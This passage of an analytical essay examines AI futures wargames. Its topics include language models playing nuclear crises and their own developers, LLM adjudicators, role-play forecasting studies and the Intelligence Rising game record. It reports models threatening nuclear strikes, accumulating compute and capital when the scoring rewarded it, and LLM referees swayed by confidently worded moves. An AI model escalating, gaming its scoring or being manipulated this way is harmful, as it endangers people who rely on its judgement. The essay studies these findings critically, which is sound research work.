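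There are now three competing explanations for the escalation. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, point to training data full of writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson suspect the game, particularly the goals it sets, but they are cautious because they had only a few runs of each version. Their models also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so at least two differences between the games could matter.

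*Age of LLM* (2026) provides some support for the view that the game is responsible. In this strategy contest between 15 models, some players launched nuclear weapons and the other side did not launch back. An earlier version of the study interpreted this as a failure of deterrence, but the current version withdraws that interpretation and attributes the pattern largely to the rules for launching.

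The set-up clearly matters a lot, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Payne's three models played under the same rules, yet Claude threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64% of its games and Gemini in 29%. More likely, a goal or deadline brings out tendencies that differ from model to model. League and Dawson propose a direct test using one model and one scenario, with four versions that vary whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a menu. A few hundred runs should be enough, which hardly anyone could afford with human players.

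This matters for AI futures exercises because they usually set goals too. The rules of Intelligence Rising, for example, define how a team wins. If models played it and attacked each other's data centres, those rules could be having the same effect as Red's instruction to settle the border dispute.

Wording has a similar influence. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models change their decisions when researchers rephrase a crisis prompt or run it again. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. People are also sensitive to framing, but nobody expects the language of a briefing to change a president's willingness to use nuclear weapons.

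### Can a model play its own maker?

In a 2026 simulation, language models play the companies that made them: Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which a company takes up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's reputation. A jury of Claude, GPT and Gemini checks the moves, scores each company's conduct and judges how well the world is doing.

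The developers ran dozens of three-year games and recognised patterns from Intelligence Rising, including races between companies and blocs that followed national borders. But they had placed the companies under two rival governments from the start and made them compete for computing power. They also found that the scoring formula heavily influenced play. The models accumulated computing power and capital when resources counted for more, and did better by being honest and restrained when the jury's opinion of their conduct counted for more.

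Having each model play its own developer is less realistic than it seems. Training shapes how Claude answers people, but what Anthropic does depends on its executives, investors, customers and competitors. There is no particular reason to expect Claude to predict their reactions to a crisis better than GPT would. Having the models swap companies would show whether the matching matters. Claude's score improved the most, perhaps because it played well, but perhaps also because it sat on the jury, which DeepSeek's model did not.

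### The adjudicator is a player too

Models increasingly do the facilitator's job as well. A few seminars at the US Army War College used them to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal. The old games had strict rules that took up too much of everyone's attention. A model that can rule on any action in seconds would also help with a problem in The Endgame, where inventive moves depended on rulings from a hurried game master.

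An AI judge's rulings can be fast without being neutral. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies lessons from human wargames to AI judges, and draws on Stephen Downes-Martin's argument that adjudicators are the dominant players in a game. Researchers should therefore study adjudicators' behaviour as closely as that of the other players, and record their reasoning as well as their verdicts. Rotating several adjudicators also makes it easier to notice when one of them is deciding the game.

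Language models acting as referees can be swayed by how players word their actions, which matters especially in games based on argument. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested models as referees of a horror role-playing game and found that ordinary differences in phrasing could lead to wrong rulings. Some models were much easier to sway than others. In an AI exercise, the player acting as president might succeed in nationalising a company because the order sounded confident. Human facilitators can be swayed by eloquence too, but they differ from one another, and players can argue with them in the debrief.

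The problem grows when one language model plays both leaders and decides what their actions achieve, as in the hawk and dove runs by Hogan and Brennen. If the model overestimates how often threats work, it will make threats too readily as a player and then reward them as an adjudicator.

### Helping players instead of replacing them

Margo Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever play a matrix game as a professional does. People bring grudges, favourites and an interest in survival, and they forget things, whereas models are optimised to produce the best answer to a task and can draw on far more information than any official remembers. Cohen also argues that a plausible final move is not enough, because professional games are mainly about how players reach decisions.

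Designers can imitate some of these human limits. Payne's software let old events fade from the models' memory but kept serious betrayals vivid. It is much harder to know how forgetful or resentful to make a simulated president. Cohen's argument is also weaker for games about AI itself, because governments may take advice from models in a real crisis, and a wargame without models would then leave out part of the decision-making. League and Dawson make this case for including models, as long as researchers study them as models rather than as stand-ins for people.

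A trial by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, took this approach. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people responded to a geopolitical crisis with help from AI assistants. Each player could choose an assistant's character, such as pacifist, aggressor or tactician. They used the assistants to check facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

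Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. Since there were only six players, that probably means three people out of four. All the respondents said their assistant seemed accurate, but only one player had asked an assistant for its sources. The trial shows that players found the assistants useful, but not that they made better decisions with them.

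The choice of model also affected the advice. In earlier tests, the small model Mistral 7B kept favouring diplomacy even when its assigned character should have favoured something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. If an organiser assigned an "aggressor" to one team, that team could therefore get diplomatic advice without the organiser noticing.

### What cheap repetition can buy

League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing it a hundred times gives a precise answer that is still wrong. Suppose officials would go to war in 20% of games and a model does so in 50%. A thousand runs will give a figure within about three percentage points of 50%, which is still far from the officials' 20%. Using several models helps reveal how they differ, but they may share biases from similar training data.

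Language models may also repeat familiar stories. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before. A model trained on text that includes AI 2027 might likewise have China steal an American company's AI at the same point as in that scenario. If this happened in a thousand games, it would mostly be evidence that the scenario is well known.

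Language models are well suited to finding faults in a game's rules, because a player does not have to resemble a real person to exploit a loophole. Before the Singapore Agreement, models could have discovered that a treaty between two governments left the companies run by the facilitator free to carry on.

Comparing a model's behavior in two versions of a game is more promising than counting how often it goes to war in one. If a model goes to war in 50% of games with a hotline and 60% without one, the hotline might help officials too, even if they fight less often in both versions. But this requires the model's bias to stay roughly the same when the rules change. It may not, as GPT-5.2 was restrained only until it faced a deadline. A few games with officials, using the same briefings and choices in both versions, would show whether the hotline has a similar effect on people.

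## Can players act as a foreign government or a rival lab would?

Human players have biases of their own, especially when they play someone from another country or company. One is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a foreign or rival actor reasons as one's own side would. For example, a British student who worries about misaligned AI might play China's president and assign talented people to safety research because that is what the student would do as president. Another is caricature, which means exaggerating how different the other side is. The same student might have Tencent obey every order from the Chinese government because Chinese companies supposedly behave that way. A player can make both mistakes in the same session, and both reduce role fidelity, which is how closely a player's decisions match those the real actor would make.

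The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that many of their mostly Western players were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Players became more confident in their roles over the four years of games, but it was not clear that the confident players were more accurate.

Even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. This weakens the study's finding that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust between countries and tended to end badly for the world. The size of the damage depended on how players portrayed the new president, and those portrayals varied a lot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the variation reflects real uncertainty about what a Republican president would do. It could also have arisen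 because players who had spent two turns building a treaty as a Democrat then had to improvise a president they did not understand. Organisers could separate these explanations by bringing in a new player after the election, preferably someone who has worked for the new president's party.

### Whose China?

The facilitators describe "China" as relatively rational and consistent in reducing catastrophic risk, and typically more responsible and predictable than the United States. People playing the Chinese government put talent into safety research, or had Tencent do so, and raised safety with American companies. The facilitators say they have grown more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the independence of Western states.

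This finding reflects the beliefs of several groups of people, none of them Chinese leaders. Many players already cared about AI safety, and they may have played China as careful because they assumed its leaders shared their concern. The rules also made it easier for China to be consistent, because only the American team faced elections, which a dice roll decided. American attempts to nationalise a company also had to pass an extra check, such as one for opposition in Congress. The facilitators considered nationalisation more acceptable in China, and they credit it with much of China's success in coordinating safe development.

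People playing China and Tencent often sat at one table and planned their actions together, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams and never told them to cooperate. People playing American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often. The Chinese state has more power over its companies than the American government has over Alphabet, but Chinese companies also have investors, rivals and commercial interests. Players who treat company and state as one actor leave out any conflict between them.

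Official Chinese statements in 2025 give the cautious portrayal some support. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. A national AI safety framework published in September listed loss of human control among the dangers.

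The games in the study had ended by July 2024, so the players could not have been copying these statements. But the statements do not show what Chinese leaders would give up for safety if they were about to lose a race. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises "safe" AI may also mean censorship or cyber defence. In the games, companies often stressed safety to governments but neglected it in private. A government could do the same, so its speeches are better evidence that it knows about a risk than that it would slow down.

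### Does role-play predict real decisions?

Around 1999, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of rival generators in trading simulations. The executives ignored the results because they contradicted their beliefs about how the market would work. One manager later admitted that the simulations had "already foretold the future".

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) tells this story before comparing three ways of predicting decisions in real conflicts. The six conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a quarrel over revenue between American football owners and players, and a protest by artists who wanted government support. Participants in all three groups read a description of a conflict and picked a decision from a list of three to six options that included the real one. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the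 time on average.

The first group, 290 people without special knowledge of the conflicts, made 207 forecasts using their own judgement. The second group, 21 experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices), made 99 forecasts. The third group, 933 people, mostly students, role-played the conflicts and produced 158 forecasts. Each player read and adopted a role before reading about the conflict. The players then met in groups and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the people using their own judgement 28%.

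In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), role-play predicted the actual decisions in nine conflicts more accurately than imagining each party's position did. Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour to think through how each party would see the situation. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, little better than the 28% expected from guessing. When groups of novices took the roles and interacted, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones.

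*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) covers five of the original six conflicts, omitting the one in which the opposing parties did not interact, and adds three new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in each study.

| Study | Conflicts | Guessing | Own judgement | Game theorists | Imagining the other side | Interacting role-players |
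|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (2002) | 6 | 27% | 28% | 37% | – | 64% |
| Green (2005) | 8 | 28% | 31% | 31% | – | 62% |
| Green and Armstrong (2011) | 9 | 28% | – | – | 31% (experts), 33% (novices) | 60% |

In some exercises, nobody plays the adversary. In RAND's Two Moonshots, for example, players discussed a deal with China and had to imagine China's answer. Green and Armstrong's results suggest that such guesses may be little better than chance, even when experienced people make them.

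### The critics and the replies

One objection is that 158 role-play forecasts sound like a lot, but they concern only six conflicts. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied that if role-players and game theorists were really equally accurate, such a result would occur only about 3% of the time. The advantage also survived when Armstrong removed the conflicts one at a time. In the later set of eight, role-players beat the game theorists every time. If each method were equally likely to come out ahead in any conflict, the chance of that would be

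(1/2)^8 ≈ 0.4%

Researchers might also choose conflicts because the outcome was surprising, which would put anyone relying on ordinary judgement at a disadvantage. Armstrong checked whether role-play helped mainly with the hard cases and found no sign of this bias. Role-play reduced errors by 48% in the three easiest conflicts and by 50% in the three hardest.

Other commentators suggested that game theorists would do better on some other kinds of conflict. Green looked up which kinds game theorists had tried to forecast, and added a dispute over an employee's pay grade, a telecoms takeover and a quarrel over river water. The game theorists improved to 39% on the new conflicts, but the role-players scored 63%.

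Most of the role-players were students, and some may not have taken the exercise seriously. Armstrong pointed out that this would have lowered role-play's score, which is a fair defence of the comparison but doesn't show that students can stand in for ministers. The nurses' dispute gives a little evidence on whether experience matters, because two of its 22 groups were made up of people such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group reached agreement in an hour and a half, but both correctly said how the dispute would have ended. Across all 22 groups, 82% were right, so the students can't have done much worse than that.

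In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) maintained that none of the commentators' concerns threatened the main conclusion. The replies are mostly convincing, but they come from a very small group of researchers. Armstrong and colleagues had collected the role-play results for four of the original six conflicts. Armstrong expected reviewers to reject the 2002 paper, and therefore told Green in advance that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. Armstrong thought it would be useful for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

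### What carries over to AI games

Only one of the eight conflicts in the 2005 study was between national governments, those of Syria and Iraq in 1975. Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the water reaching Iraq, and both countries were massing troops on their border. Nine of ten role-playing groups predicted the real decision, compared with 51% of people using their own judgement. Guessing would be expected to be right 33% of the time.

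The students did not know they were playing Iraq and Syria, because Green had disguised the names of the parties and nobody recognised the dispute. They therefore could not have imitated either government's political culture, and their success in predicting what the two countries would do must have come from the interests in the briefing and the pressure of bargaining. This is encouraging for AI exercises if their briefings get China's interests right. But it is not evidence that a Western player can think like a Chinese leader, and once the role card names China, the player's stereotypes also affect how they play.

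Organisers could measure the effect of those stereotypes by giving some groups a role card for "China" and others a card for "Country B" with the same interests, resources and powers. If the players running "China" controlled its companies much more tightly than those running "Country B", the name would explain the difference. The players might be drawing on real knowledge about China or on a caricature, but the organisers would know which decisions to ask specialists about.

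AI futures games are also harder than Green's experiments, because players do not choose from a list that includes the right answer, and each decision changes the situation for the next. If role-players had a 62% chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, and the chances were independent, they would get all five right only about 9% of the time (0.62^5). Real decisions are not independent, and a story with one wrong step can still be useful, but accuracy on a single decision is weak evidence of accuracy over a ten-year history.

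### Playing a rival lab

Playing another AI company may not be easier than playing the Chinese government, even for a Californian engineer. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but knew much less about technology executives and heads of AI labs. A president works within a constitution and is covered closely by the press, while a lab's most important decisions may be known to only a few dozen people.

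Secrecy has made these roles harder to play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that AI research, once very open, has become much more secretive, so people who rely on public information may have a badly mistaken picture of what labs are doing. Someone playing a rival lab's chief executive has to guess how capable the lab's unreleased models are, how much computing power it devotes to safety and what its staff would refuse to do. A role sheet can fill these gaps only with its writer's guesses.

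Leadership matters more in a company than in most ministries, and it can change within days. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him days later after most of the staff threatened to leave. A role sheet written that month might have needed two corrections before anyone used it.

Lab employees know the most about labs, and the AI Futures Project's players have included researchers from several competing companies. A researcher who plays a rival company will understand the technical choices, but may assume that the rival has the same safety reviews and internal politics as the researcher's own employer, which is a form of mirror-imaging. Or the researcher may play the rival as reckless, which makes the employer look responsible by comparison. An assigned role can change how people interpret a briefing, and years of working for a competitor could easily have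 a stronger effect. Employees may also know things about the industry that they are not free to use in a game.

This affects another Intelligence Rising finding, that players generally portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end of the game. The companies may well be like that, but outsiders played them in most games. The finding would be more convincing if employees in the few games held for AI companies also acted irresponsibly when playing their own company. If they did so only when playing a competitor, it would be better evidence of rivalry between companies.

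### Choosing better players

The easiest remedy is to give players role briefs. Avin and colleagues gave them sheets on both the organisation and the character. Organisers can state in a brief that a minister needs another ministry's approval, or that a company is short of money, but they should let the player decide what follows. If they describe China as "cautious about AI risk", they have decided one of the game's results in advance. Green checked descriptions with people who had taken part in the dispute. This is worth copying where possible, but nobody can do it for decisions ten years away.

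Area specialists can correct errors about institutions that neither the players nor the facilitator would notice. Organisers should include them in the game as players or advisers rather than ask them afterwards what China would have done, because experts who only imagined being the other side forecast poorly in Green and Armstrong's test. Those experts were naval students, though, not people who had spent their careers studying the parties, so the test doesn't show how well a China specialist would forecast alone.

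Nationals of the country bring its language and political assumptions, and they may object when others portray it crudely. But nationality is not enough, as the Americans who struggled to play the other party's president show. A Chinese graduate student in Britain may have no more experience of the Politburo than a British student. The Chinese student may also be wary of playing China's leaders frankly in front of strangers, which could make the portrayal blander than the student's real opinion.

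The best use of a limited budget is probably to have several teams play the same role separately. Three teams could receive the same crisis and each decide China's response without seeing the others' answers. In Green's 2005 study, combining the decisions of separate role-playing groups gave an accurate forecast for seven of the eight conflicts, although individual groups were right only 62% of the time. If the three teams disagree, the facilitator knows that the story could go more than one way at that point.

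But combining answers removes only the errors that differ between groups. Three teams of AI safety students may all wrongly play China as careful. A better test would use one team of specialists, one of Chinese nationals and one of the usual players, because they are less likely to share mistakes.

### ChatGPT as Russia

Organisers who cannot find someone to play a credible adversary can also ask a language model to do it. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a test that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, which took the role of Russia. In the game, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform with a military escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

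The institute's instructions gave Russian institutions different weights, with the largest for Putin's regime, and penalized actions that risked escalation. The model had to balance these factors and make one national decision per turn. A gamemaster checked its answers for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. In response, some NATO players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared a public relations defeat. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia recognised the mixture of pressure and deniability from real Russian behaviour.

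They also found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat, took a disproportionate step or sent the kind of personal message that Putin might send to another leader. The Russia it played had no corruption, delays or confused orders. Wolfe suggests this was because of the penalty for escalation and the tendency of language models to give reasoned, consensus-style answers. The penalty alone could explain much of the caution, so the game is weak evidence about how the model would play Russia without it. In Payne's nuclear games, described earlier, models playing under different rules made nuclear threats constantly.

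The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. It cited a maritime safety convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention does not provide for such zones. A newer model would probably make fewer of these errors, and a specialist could catch many of the rest before the players saw them.

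Making the model behave more like Putin is harder. Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader's tolerance for risk, sensitivity to humiliation and taste for brinkmanship. This would address the reviewers' complaints, but it would also build their view of Russia into the game. If the revised model responded aggressively to a humiliation, the reviewers would find it realistic because it had been built on their theory. The game could help NATO officers rehearse for that kind of Russia, but it could not show whether the theory was right.

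Wolfe acknowledges that an adversary's behaviour is inherently difficult to validate. The game had no human Russia team for comparison, and some of the judges had just played against the model. A stronger test would give the same briefing to the model, a team of Russia specialists and a team of ordinary officers, then have other specialists rate the moves without knowing who made them. If the raters also found the Russia specialists' moves too rational, the briefing would be a more likely cause than the model.

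## Do repeated games reveal real dynamics or only the rules?

One unusual player can decide a single game, but if group after group runs into the same trouble, the players' personalities are probably not the cause. The cause may be something about the competition to build AI that real governments and companies would also face, or it may be the game's rules, which are the same every time.

The most detailed evidence comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study of 43 games of Intelligence Rising, published in *Futures* in 2025 after a 2024 preprint. It draws on almost 200 hours of play. The three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, also helped design the game and wrote the study with Alexander Saeri. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

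### Patterns gathered from memory

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after every game, listing the main events at each stage and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and agreements between companies. They completed it for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For many of the others they had only their memories, some of which were almost four years old. They had found online games harder to follow because players were talking in several video chats and sending private messages at the same time.

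Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of the forms from their own games. Working separately, each listed what policymakers needed to know, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their views. The three then put their answers on virtual sticky notes and together sorted them into groups.

Writing the lists separately stopped the most confident person from setting the agenda. But the three had been exchanging lessons from their games for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. The method is also better at finding memorable stories than at showing how often they occurred. The results mostly describe frequency with phrases such as "quite a few games", and a nuclear strike in the last turn is easier to remember than a quiet game about data protection.

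### What kept happening

Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Teams hacked each other and sometimes bribed a rival's employees, and most teams secretly did things they condemned in public. Theft mattered most near the end of the game. One side often led in AI and the other in cyber power, so a single successful theft in the last turn could erase a lead built over the whole game.

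Companies usually sided with their own government, which turned the game into a contest between an American bloc and a Chinese one. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. Governments tended to respond to harms that AI products had already caused. Global stability could fall from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Some governments took strong action on AI safety early on, then lost interest and turned to other goals.

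Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop the most advanced systems jointly, and usually at least one party broke it. Players rarely prioritized auditing the companies, though audits might have exposed the cheating.

Finally, as mentioned earlier, no team chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns.

### Why nobody waited, although pauses worked

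The same study reports that pausing AI development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe. This is compatible with the finding that nobody waited, because the two decisions come at different points in the game. During an early pause, nobody has a finished system, so a team that stops isn't giving up a victory. When the facilitator later asks a team whether to deploy, it has one, a rival may be one dice roll behind, and the session is nearly over. Groups that agreed to pause may also never have reached the deployment decision, in which case those that faced it would mostly be groups that had been racing.

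In the game recounted earlier, China's player did spend years checking CAIS before deploying it. That game may not be one of the 43, or the facilitators may not have counted the checks as a delay. Either way, China had already beaten everyone else, so it risked very little by waiting. This suggests that teams refuse to wait out of fear of a rival rather than indifference to safety.

It is harder to tell whether pauses cause good endings. In earlier games, Avin and colleagues noticed that players who were inclined to cooperate from the start made safety agreements more easily. Such players might have done well without a pause. A pause also leaves more time for safety research, which players expected to improve their odds in the final roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games included a pause, and they call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

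The explanation suggested earlier, that a team that waits may lose, depends partly on formal victory conditions, which were introduced only in the online version. In the few games of the 2019 tabletop version that Avin and colleagues had run, players almost always kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous. Formal victory conditions therefore can't be the whole explanation. The technology tree may be part of it, since players who can see a diagram of future inventions will naturally want to reach the end.

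### Which patterns come from the rules?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game mechanic beside most of their patterns, so readers can sort the patterns by how much the rules contributed to them.

| Pattern | Relevant part of the game | Contribution of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Elections disrupt American plans | A presidential election every second turn | Nearly guarantee it |
| Several teams finish the most advanced AI together | Two-year turns and simultaneous moves | Nearly guarantee it once teams are level |
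| Teams steal AI research | Cyber scores and secret actions | Encourage it |
| The side falling behind attacks | Victory for the first team to finish safely | Encourage it |
| Parties break agreements | A secret question about whether they will comply | Encourage it |
| Governments react late | Products that create harms, and two policy actions per turn | Encourage it |
| Companies and governments form national blocs | Two governments, each with companies from its own country | Make it possible, but players chose it without instruction |

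The elections are hardly a finding, because the designers built them into the game. The rules also help produce simultaneous finishes. When each turn covers two years, a company can finish 20 months after its rival and still finish in the same turn. With the dice from the earlier worked turn, a company with five talent has an 87% chance of completing a project. If two such companies attempt the last step in the same turn, both will succeed about 75% of the time (0.87 × 0.87). The facilitator can also bring the teams level by announcing that someone else has published the necessary breakthrough.

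The rules encourage cyber theft but don't require it. A team can steal in secret, and a big enough lead in cyber power wins the game outright. Players still decide whether to attack and whom. Stealing a model is cheaper than building one, which would tempt a real government much as it tempts players. But the game can't show how often real theft would succeed, since success in the game depends on the dice and the facilitator.

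Attacks by the losing side are harder to interpret. Under the rules, a team loses if its rival safely deploys the most advanced AI, so even an attack that will probably fail is better than doing nothing. A real government that came second would still have a country to protect from retaliation. The facilitators still became more worried about such attacks, because a government might expect a rival's AI to end its independence. If leaders believed that, the game's incentives would be fairly realistic. But that belief depends on how much power AI will give its owner, which is an assumption built into the games.

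Players may break some agreements because the facilitator asks whether they will. In some games, the facilitator privately asked each party to a treaty whether it would comply or try to cheat, and indicated how easy cheating would be given the effort the players had put into verification. Real governments already know they can cheat, but a player who had been planning to comply might take the question as a hint.

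National blocs are the pattern most likely to have come from the players rather than the rules, since the Chinese teams came up with the idea of planning together themselves. The choice of teams doesn't force such blocs. In the 2019 version, which had the same balance of teams, Avin and colleagues saw several kinds of stable alliance, including between the two governments and between the heads of rival AI labs. The blocs in the later games therefore probably reflect how the mostly Western players expected American and Chinese companies to behave. That expectation may well be right, but people who already hold it learn little from seeing it acted out.

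### How much do 43 games prove?

Suppose that a team delays deployment in a fraction *p* of all games of this kind. If the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 of them is (1 − *p*)^43. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.07

With 95% confidence, teams would delay in no more than about 7% of games. Memory is probably reliable here, because a facilitator would remember the one team that waited. Using only the 17 games with a completed form raises the upper bound to 16%. The 7% bound is also slightly too low, because some of the 43 games it covers ended before anyone could deploy the most advanced AI.

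A bigger problem is that the games were not independent. One person ran 33 of them alone, and the same facilitator is likely to describe the danger and offer the delay in much the same way each time. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation. At 0, two games with the same facilitator are no more alike than any other two, and at 1, all of a facilitator's games turn out the same way. Nobody has measured the correlation for Intelligence Rising, so the figure of 0.2 used here is an assumption. Treating the 43 games as three equal groups of about 14.3, which ignores the ten games with more than one facilitator, the number of independent games they are worth is

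43 / (1 + (14.3 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 12

Zero delays in 12 independent games gives an upper bound of about 22%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent games | Upper bound on delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

More games with the same three facilitators would not help much. With a correlation of 0.2 between games run by the same facilitator, even a thousand games would give only about as much information as 15 independent ones. New facilitators would help more, and the team has been adding them since 2023.

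All of these bounds apply only to players of this game. They can't show how often a real AI company would delay a dangerous system, because all 43 games used essentially the same rules and most of the players came from similar circles. Correcting for the number of facilitators can't make up for the lack of variation in the rules.

### Turning a wargame into an experiment

In experimental wargames, researchers change one rule at a time, as suggested earlier, but they also assign the change at random and define the outcomes beforehand. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) argues for using experimental methods in wargaming. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) explains how political scientists can run their own games or use the records of old ones, and how to deal with problems such as recruitment and bias.

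Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, welcomes that work but wants more attention to adjudicators. They work under time pressure, often have their own teaching goals, and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go.

In the online game *SIGNAL*, three players run invented countries, two of which have nuclear weapons, on a map of hexagons for up to five rounds. Software applies the rules in place of an adjudicator and records every move. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used the game to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as bombs with a low explosive yield, make nuclear war more likely. Some strategists think leaders would be more willing to use such weapons, while others think the weapons strengthen deterrence.

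In 209 games, the two nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they had tailored weapons as well. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both groups. The odds were 2% higher with tailored weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with 425 games, the results are compatible with tailored weapons reducing the share of games with nuclear use by about eight percentage points or increasing it by about nine.

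The players also knew which round would be the last, so they could use a nuclear weapon then without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the last round, the share of games with nuclear use fell to 61% without tailored weapons and 66% with them. The odds of nuclear use were 24% higher with tailored weapons, but the difference was still not statistically significant. So some of the nuclear use probably happened because the game had a fixed end.

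The same could be true of the attacks and broken treaties late in Intelligence Rising. Its players know roughly when the session will end, and they don't have to live with the consequences. The organisers could test this by rolling a die after each turn to decide whether the game continues. If betrayals still cluster around the arrival of the most advanced AI, the approaching end of the session is probably not the reason.

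Reddie and Goldblum also tested the effect of tailored weapons in a survey of 208 people, with crises modelled on those in the game. This time the effect was large. About 33% of those with only high-yield weapons recommended using a nuclear weapon at some point, compared with 64% of those who also had tailored ones. The second group had more nuclear options, and no opponent could hit back, which may explain part of the gap. A researcher who had used only the survey would have been much more confident that tailored weapons are dangerous.

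### A surprising result and a weak one

An experiment can also contradict what experts expect. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 115 teams, 580 players in all, lead an invented nuclear power through two crises. The researchers randomly assigned each team to learn that it could hack the rival's nuclear command system, that its own system was vulnerable, both, or neither. The outcomes included launching a nuclear weapon, putting nuclear forces on alert and attacking the rival's nuclear arsenal.

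The teams showed no immediate sign that a vulnerable command system would lead a country to strike first out of fear, the risk most scholars had warned about. The greater danger came from teams that could hack their rival, because they became overconfident and more willing to attack its nuclear forces. But each team played alone, and nobody adjudicated its moves, according to the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, a public archive record of the series. This design removes the facilitator's influence, but also the bargaining and betrayal between teams that make Intelligence Rising interesting.

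The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (August 2025) argued for using experimental wargames to study how AI might affect nuclear crises. Small experiments can establish little, as an earlier one on this subject shows. CSIS randomly divided 29 players into two groups facing the same crisis. Only one group knew how far the rival country had adopted AI. Each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices in the first round did not differ significantly.

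CSIS concluded that the level of AI capability did not change how players handled the early crisis, and that this contradicts the view of AI as inherently escalatory. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. With about 15 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was very large, such as 25% of one group choosing a response and 75% of the other. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their choices were not fully independent. And the experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI, so it could not show how a crisis without AI would have gone.

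### What better evidence about AI games would need

The first step toward better evidence would be to keep better records. Reddie (2024) complains that wargamers often collect data only incidentally, keep it to themselves and treat their designs as intellectual property. Intelligence Rising could provide better records with fairly little effort, since its online games ran mainly on Google Slides and Discord, where players' moves and messages are already in writing. With the players' consent, people who had not run the games could read these records and count how often each pattern occurred.

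Organizers would need to define terms such as "delay" before play. A delay might mean that a team able to deploy the most advanced AI waits at least one full turn and gives safety as the reason. That definition would settle whether China's years of checks counted. RAND's repeated crisis sessions would also benefit from defining terms in advance.

The private question about cheating would be a good first rule to randomise. Suppose teams break 50% of treaties without the question and 80% with it. The organisers would need about 39 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running all 78 at the pace of the 43 games would take about seven years, and only a few of those 43 included such a treaty. A shorter game could begin with the treaty already signed and cover only the last two turns, but the players would then have no history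 of building trust, which might be what makes a treaty hold. Organisers could use language models to help find the rules that matter most before recruiting people.

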